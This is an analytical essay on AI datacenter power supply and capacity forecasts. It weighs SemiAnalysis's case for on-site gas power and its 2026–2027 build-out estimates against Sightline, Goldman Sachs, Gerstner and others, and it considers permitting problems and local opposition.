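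Small units also make it easier to plan for breakdowns. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW datacenter with 26 engines of 11 MW each. Twenty-three run at about 80% of full power, so if one fails the others can make up the loss, and three are spare. The owner therefore pays for 286 MW of capacity to use 200 MW. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this extra capacity is the main reason on-site power usually costs more than grid power.

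### Meta's Ohio campus

Owners can save much of that money if they accept more interruptions. The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, which leaves roughly six hours a year without power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's own AI datacenters aim for 99% availability, which allows up to 88 hours a year without power, and have no backup generators.

At its campus near Columbus, Ohio, Meta put up tent-like datacenters between two sites that already had substations. It had no time to build a third substation, so it ran a new line from the existing two. The line added no generation or transmission capacity, and Eliahou Ontiveros expected Meta would have to cut the new datacenters' power use on peak summer days.

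The pipeline company Williams was meanwhile building two 200 MW gas plants there for Meta. One combines 15 turbines of three models with 15 small engines, for a total of 306 MW. Pandey and colleagues took the mixture as a sign that Williams cared more about speed than easy maintenance.

SemiAnalysis gives conflicting accounts of how the campus gets its power. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues wrote that the campus would remain mainly on the local utility's system. In June, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Meta had designed it never to connect to PJM's grid. But in the Catalyst interview, recorded at about the same time, he described lines from substations that were already connected. The June statement might apply to the gas plants and the buildings they serve, but it cannot be true of the whole campus.

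Meta is also an unusual case, because it runs its own services and has no cloud customers who pay for guaranteed uptime. In August 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros expected inference customers to insist on a steady power supply. He and his colleagues have since argued that AI developers now accept more interruptions for inference as well as training. They say tenants are more lenient because "they have nowhere to go". Tenants could therefore become stricter again if power became easier to find.

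### Flexible load

A datacenter that can tolerate 88 hours a year without power could instead stay on the grid and cut its use when demand peaks. In February 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that existing US power systems could take on 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25% of their yearly consumption. That is less than the total additions SemiAnalysis forecast over four years, but it would cover those for 2026 and 2027 with about 25 GW to spare. The estimate leaves out transmission limits, so it is more relevant to the shortage of generation than to Kann's concern about wires.

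Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible datacenter demand could free up tens of gigawatts. They expect on-site power to win in the near term because commercial and regulatory obstacles will slow flexible load, but they leave the details for a later report. PJM sees evidence that AI work is more flexible than older datacenter work and wants the industry to prove how much. It already offers a strong incentive by counting 91% of each megawatt of promised cuts as capacity, close to the 96% it counts for a nuclear plant.

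Texas has started to add flexible terms to its grid connection rules. Under one arrangement that took effect in July 2026, a datacenter can connect at 150 MW if it lets the grid operator cut its draw to 100 MW when lines are congested. Another lets a 1,000 MW site with its own power plant connect if it never draws more than 100 MW from the grid.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' case for on-site power is weakest where it depends on buyers tolerating interruptions. Without that tolerance, on-site plants cost too much. But buyers who can tolerate interruptions are also good candidates for flexible grid service, which could save them the price of a power plant where power lines already exist.

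### The reply to critics

By September 2026, critics had called on-site power a "science experiment" and "literally the dumbest thing that human beings have ever attempted to do". Holbrook and colleagues answered on 10 September that SemiAnalysis was tracking 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI datacenters, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft had signed for more than 5 GW that year, and Google, long the most reluctant, was installing gas turbines at a Texas campus.

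These orders show that the largest buyers are serious, but few of the plants are running. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of US datacenter computing by the end of the year, although they write elsewhere that the 3 GW is already running. They also describe speculators who have ordered turbines without a site to put them on, and a resale market supplied partly by failed projects. So some of the 75 GW may never power the datacenters it was ordered for.

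Outside estimates agree that on-site power is growing, but not on how much. *Bypassing the Grid*, by the independent project tracker Cleanview, also finds developers turning to truck-mounted generators, ship engines and refurbished turbines. The consultancy McKinsey expects on-site power to meet 25–33% of new datacenter demand through 2030, according to an investment bank's note reported by Latitude Media. If on-site power supplied just half of the additions SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2028 to 2030, and none before then, it would still account for about 39% of all additions from 2026 to 2030.

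Holbrook and colleagues reply to the cost objection that buyers will gladly pay twice as much to start sooner. They largely agree with the critics on permits and reliability. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides needs a full federal review, which can add years. At their example emission rate, a 259 MW plant running all year reaches that limit. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already poor, the limit is 25 tons, which a plant of about 26 MW would reach.

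Developers therefore choose their states carefully. xAI put its second Memphis datacenter in Tennessee and the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to a year as "temporary" equipment without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. Oracle switched to fuel cells at its delayed New Mexico site. These emit far less nitrogen oxide than turbines, but they still emit carbon dioxide. Holbrook and colleagues treat pollution almost entirely as a permitting problem, so they offer no real answer to climate objections.

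A plant without a grid connection must also do some of the grid's work, absorbing sudden swings in power demand from AI training and supplying enough current during a short circuit to trip the breakers. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their normal current, but fuel cells and batteries can deliver at most about twice theirs, so a site that relies on them needs extra equipment. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that no technology yet overcomes every obstacle, from permits and fuel to skilled labour. This is more cautious than the claim that on-site power offers certainty.

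### The prediction about turbine orders

On Catalyst, Eliahou Ontiveros forecast that gas turbine orders would peak in 2026, a prediction he called "pretty bold". He said utilities had placed most of the orders and would now slow down because manufacturers had sold out for 2028, the year that mattered most. He expected datacenter companies in a hurry to buy engines and fuel cells instead.

Gas turbine orders were still rising when he spoke. GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, increased its backlog and reservations from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. Martucci (2026) reported on 23 July, in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, that the company was taking reservations for 2031. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, puts worldwide orders in 2025 at more than 100 GW and expects further growth. S&P Global, using a narrower count,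 recorded orders for 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026, after 51 GW in all of 2025.

Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* hints at a downturn in orders, but one slower period is weak evidence. A record 2026 would fit both his forecast and the opposite one, so only the orders for 2027 can settle the question. His reasoning already looks doubtful, though, because customers who are reserving turbines for 2031 have plainly not given up on equipment that will not arrive by 2028.

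## Disputed forecasts of how much datacenter capacity will be built

The case for on-site power depends on how fast companies will build datacenters, which SemiAnalysis forecasts with its Datacenter Industry Model. In 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues defended that forecast against a widely repeated claim that half of the year's US datacenters were running late, and then against an investor who predicted about half as much construction in 2027 as SemiAnalysis did.

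### How the model treats a single project

The model works building by building. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* lists satellite images, permits, property records, power usage and freedom-of-information requests as evidence. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) adds that the firm orders new satellite photographs of particular sites, visits some of them and follows the social media pages of local opponents.

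The analysts also have to decide which announcements to believe, since a developer can announce a gigawatt campus before it has a customer or a permit. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project high-risk until the developer has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power and approved permits. They also look for orders of the equipment that takes longest to arrive. If a project falls short, they generally forecast its capacity for 2028 or later, whatever date the developer has given.

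They then follow a project's progress, as they did with a 300 MW campus planned in New Jersey for Nebius, a neocloud. The developer, DataOne, had never built a datacenter in the US. In March 2025 it promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

The shell of the first building went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and fitting the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In September an executive said the 50 MW building was nearly finished, but satellite images showed only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. That half opened around October. On 15 December workers were still installing the other chillers, so the site had about 25 MW running, a quarter of what DataOne had promised by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis estimates that the building reached 50 MW in January or February 2026, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still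 consider very fast.

Chillers are a useful clue because servers can't run for long without cooling. They limit how much server capacity a building can support, but they don't prove that anyone has installed the servers. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they spotted the Nebius delay, but their account was written afterwards and doesn't give the date of their first warning.

### Was half of 2026 running late?

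Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy projects, published the opposing estimate. In February, its *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) estimated that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 might not be finished that year. Sightline's database listed 777 projects larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Wang saw no sign of progress on the other 11 GW, although a datacenter typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Of the capacity expected in 2025, 26% was delayed.

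The 30–50% range is a judgement based on those facts. The 11 GW is 69% of the total, so Wang already assumed that some of those projects would open on time.

Sightline's February figures of 16 GW and 5 GW are worldwide, as its announcement made clear (Sightline Climate, 2026). On 1 April, Bloomberg (2026) published separate Sightline figures for the US, with 12 GW due in 2026 and a third of that, about 4 GW, under construction. Bloomberg wrote that almost half of the US datacenters planned for the year would probably be delayed or cancelled. TechSpot (2026) mistakenly gave the worldwide figures as American. Knuhtsen and colleagues, in their rebuttal of 18 June, also mistakenly compared the worldwide 5 GW with the American 12 GW. Talk of cancellation also went beyond Sightline's evidence, since the firm had counted only nine cancelled projects, according to Latitude Media (2026).

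Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline misses much of the construction. They count more than 5 GW under way at two hyperscalers alone, excluding buildings that developers were putting up for tenants. They also say that most of the supposedly late capacity was never going to open in 2026. One company, Energy Abundance, announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. Cloudburst planned 1.2 GW in Texas, with only 50 MW due in 2026, but they say some public estimates count the full 1.2 GW.

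SemiAnalysis doesn't show that Sightline's estimate is one of those estimates. It also calls the figures "vibe-coded", meaning someone asked an AI tool to collect press releases and believed the result. Sightline does use AI to gather data, but it says its analysts add their own research. The two sides are closer than the insult suggests, because Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, which is also SemiAnalysis's view.

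Another count supports the complaint about missing sites. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), Sightline found that nearly 6 GW of capacity opened worldwide in 2025. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts the figure at 8.5 GW for the US alone, using data from the tracking firm Aterio. Sightline leaves out small projects and any announced before 2024, which may explain much of the difference.

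A larger count still shows delays. The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies found 24 GW scheduled for the US in 2026, twice Sightline's figure, but only 12 GW of it under construction. Adding the 2.2 GW that Goldman Sachs counted as finished in the first quarter gives about 14 GW, which is also short of the 21 GW of new US capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast in June for 2026. Some of the gap could come from how capacity is measured, since a gigawatt may mean critical IT power or everything a site draws. For the rest, either Jefferies has also missed several gigawatts or SemiAnalysis's forecast is too high.

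Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that over six months of alarming headlines, their forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% for datacenters that North American hyperscalers build themselves and less than 5% for leased ones. This small change is evidence that they had already discounted the weak projects, but not that their total was right.

There is less disagreement about equipment. Bloomberg blamed shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries for many of the delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that most critical items take more than a year to arrive, and that manufacturers quote three to five years for one transformer part. They say the largest companies manage this by ordering before construction starts, paying deposits to hold their place in line and quietly buying from Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg's example of a fast project, Crusoe's campus in Abilene, also depended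 on early orders.

### Oracle's site in New Mexico

Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that some well-funded projects are badly late. Their main example is the campus that the developer STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The plan was to power it with two separate gas plants, each with a requested emissions limit just under the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 comments, the regulators postponed their decision to July and ordered a public hearing.

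Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells would still need gas, and the site depended on a single new pipeline. New Mexico's land office refused to let it cross state land. In May the federal energy regulator began a full review, after the pipeline company failed to get approval from the state's historic preservation office. The company then said in sworn filings that it had no workable alternative route.

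SemiAnalysis moved its forecast for first power at the site from 2027 to 2029. Oracle had told investors on 10 June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. The disagreement is a good test of the model because the two dates are far apart and the public will be able to see which was closer.

### Fifty gigawatts in one year

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast in *Datacenters 2027* on 19 October that the world would add 50 GW of datacenters in 2027. They compare this with duplicating, in a single year, all the datacenter capacity that existed at the end of 2024. The comparison suggests they mean critical IT power, because the firm used that unit in its 2024 estimate of the world total, which was 49 GW for 2023.

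They were answering Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter, who had shown SemiAnalysis's data on the All-In podcast. Gerstner called its forecast of 43 GW for 2027 too aggressive and said he had a "hunch" that the figure would be about 25 GW.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues don't publicly explain why Gerstner's chart had 43 GW and their title has 50. Gerstner may have used an older version of the forecast, which would mean that SemiAnalysis had since raised it by 16%. The 43 GW is unlikely to be a US figure. If US additions grow at a constant percentage rate from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, the firm's June forecasts for those years, they reach about 30 GW in 2027. Gerstner and SemiAnalysis therefore barely disagree if his own number covers only the US.

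Other forecasts cover different areas and periods. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts a little over 100 GW in five years, half of what companies have announced worldwide. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) forecasts 183 GW in the US alone by 2032.

| Forecast | New capacity | Area | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 50 GW in 2027 | World | Probably critical IT power |
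| Gerstner | About 25 GW in 2027 | Unstated, probably world | A personal estimate |
| Goldman Sachs | 36.3 GW in 2027 | US | Scheduled capacity, possibly after a discount for delays |
| TechInsights | Over 100 GW in five years | World | Capacity it expects companies to build |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 183 GW by 2032 | US | Completed projects |

Goldman Sachs's figure of 36.3 GW is the most useful comparison, but it is unclear whether it already accounts for delays. The bank expects only about half of the capacity scheduled over the next two years to open on time. If 36.3 GW is the developers' schedule, half of it is 18 GW, well below SemiAnalysis's implied 30 GW for the US. But the bank also forecasts a US total of 95 GW by the end of 2027, which its numbers reach only if the full 36.3 GW is included. If that figure already accounts for delays, Goldman Sachs is more optimistic about the US than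 SemiAnalysis was in June.

The best evidence for the high forecast is a set of satellite images of 40 campuses. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say the campuses will deliver more than 24 GW in 2027, and that most are more than half built, with cooling and electrical equipment already outside. If they are right, these campuses alone would nearly reach Gerstner's worldwide total, and the firm says hundreds of other sites are also well advanced.

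Sightline's data from the spring looked very different. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reported Sightline's finding that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction. Builders have started more sites since then, but those probably don't explain the gap, because a campus that was more than half finished in October had probably broken ground by April. Small sites can't explain it either, because the 40 campuses average 600 MW each. The two firms must disagree about which big sites are under construction or when they will open, unless many of the 40 date from before 2024. A building whose equipment is arriving can also still be months from full power, as Nebius found.

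Leases are the other main evidence. The report's subtitle gives $1.3 trillion of leases signed so far in 2026, while the text gives slightly under $1 trillion of leases that tenants can't cancel. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues don't publicly explain the difference. The larger figure may include leases that tenants can cancel, in which case the smaller one is better evidence of demand. Neither figure shows how much capacity will open in 2027, because leases run for many years and tenants can sign them for buildings that open late.

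Financing could also slow construction. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, so 50 GW would cost about $2 trillion, spread over several years. The five biggest US spenders will together invest more than $800 billion in 2026, for the first time exceeding what their operations bring in. They increasingly rely on leases and debt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues accept that interest rates will have to rise to attract enough capital.

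A chipmaker can help finance datacenters by guaranteeing a customer's debts. On Catalyst, Eliahou Ontiveros credited Google with doing this first on a large scale. Google promised to cover payments for about a gigawatt of datacenters if Anthropic or its cloud supplier Fluidstack failed to pay, and in return it sold more of its own AI chips. In 2026 he also predicted that Nvidia would use its balance sheet to support neoclouds. By October he and his colleagues were citing a SemiAnalysis report on Nvidia's financial support for its customers, so by the firm's own account the prediction appears to have come true. Such guarantees make datacenters easier to build, but they leave the chipmaker with losses if demand falls.

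Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. Elon Musk expects a surplus of AI hardware instead. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) quotes him as saying that about 15 GW of AI hardware made in 2027 will go unused that year for lack of transformers, wiring and cooling. He called this a consensus estimate but gave no source. If SemiAnalysis is right about chips, some of the 50 GW of datacenter capacity it forecasts could open partly empty, so a correct forecast of buildings would still overstate the growth in computing power.

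### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2024 Patel and colleagues forecast that datacenters worldwide would need 96 GW of critical IT power by 2026, about 40 GW of it for AI. The total looks about right. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate of 103 GW from the property firm JLL, though JLL may measure capacity differently.

Electricity use is a poor check on the total because estimates of it vary too widely. With the 80% utilisation and PUE of 1.25 from the 2024 report, 96 GW would consume about 840 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Estimates for 2025 range from 485 TWh, which Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* attributes to the International Energy Agency (IEA), to 788 TWh, in Bayern Innovativ's *What impact does AI have on electricity consumption?* (2026).

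The forecast of 40 GW for AI looks too high, or at least early. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead. At a PUE of 1.25, that is 24 GW of critical IT power, so reaching 40 GW would require adding 16 GW during 2026. The consultancy Gartner has a lower forecast. According to Tom's Hardware, Gartner expects AI servers to use 31% of the 565 TWh that datacenters consume in 2026, or about 175 TWh, which is about 25 GW at 80% utilisation.

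Patel and colleagues' forecast was still closer to Gartner's figure than the IEA forecast they were criticising. The IEA had suggested that AI datacenters would use 90 TWh in 2026, or about 10 GW, and Gartner's figure is nearly double that.

SemiAnalysis's record of forecasting CoreWeave's capacity is more mixed than the firm suggests. Core Scientific, which builds datacenters for CoreWeave, had promised it 250 MW by the end of 2025, some of it in Denton, Texas. Satellite images from 29 October showed several buildings in Denton without chillers. SemiAnalysis correctly warned its clients of delays before CoreWeave published its third-quarter results, and Knuhtsen and colleagues reproduce the warning. They also say they "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. But they wrote this in June, before the outcome could be known, and the figure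 they matched was CoreWeave's own target.

SemiAnalysis also says it was the first to notice that Microsoft had paused its leasing, in December 2024. Knuhtsen and colleagues call their forecasts "the most reliable" but do not publish an error rate. Epoch AI (2026), by comparison, reports that its estimates of a site's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site it puts at 100 MW would usually have between 71 and 140 MW.

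They have a commercial reason to say so, since free public estimates compete with the model that SemiAnalysis sells. Much of their evidence is also behind the firm's paywall. Knuhtsen and colleagues refer readers to the model to find out whether Nebius will meet its 2026 target, and in the October report, the names of the two hyperscalers behind the surge in construction are available only to subscribers. However, having paying clients also gives the firm a strong reason to be accurate.

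In *The AI Power Surge*, Smith, Majkut and colleagues project that generative AI will need about 84 GW in the US by 2030 if growth stays fast. They calibrated their model with SemiAnalysis's private data, so their projection isn't an independent check on the firm's.

### Local opposition

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that local opposition has had almost no effect on the capacity arriving in 2026. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues name four Indiana counties that passed such bans, but none of them had datacenters. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there anyway. Most of the projects that opponents stopped had no equipment on order and no grid connection. Experienced developers often hold several sites, so they can withdraw from one and build at another.

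Others think local opposition has a larger effect. Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance had become "a true material driver of attrition". According to The Register's *NIMBY pushback begins to bite US datacenter buildout*, the property firm CBRE found that capacity under construction in the main US markets fell in the second half of 2025 for the first time since 2020, as opponents disrupted planning approvals. CBRE's finding covers building work as well as announcements, though construction may have moved elsewhere, as SemiAnalysis would expect.

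Opposition to datacenters has since grown. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and the news outlet Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These votes came too late to change much in 2026, so they don't refute what Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June. They matter more for the end of the decade, because the model puts early-stage projects in 2028 and later, and opponents find those easiest to stop. Developers have asked US utilities to connect more than a terawatt of large new customers, so they could lose most of those projects and still have enough left to build 84 GW in 2030. But the remaining projects would need places willing to take them, and Oracle's experience in New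 Mexico suggests that local opposition can delay even a well-funded project by two years.
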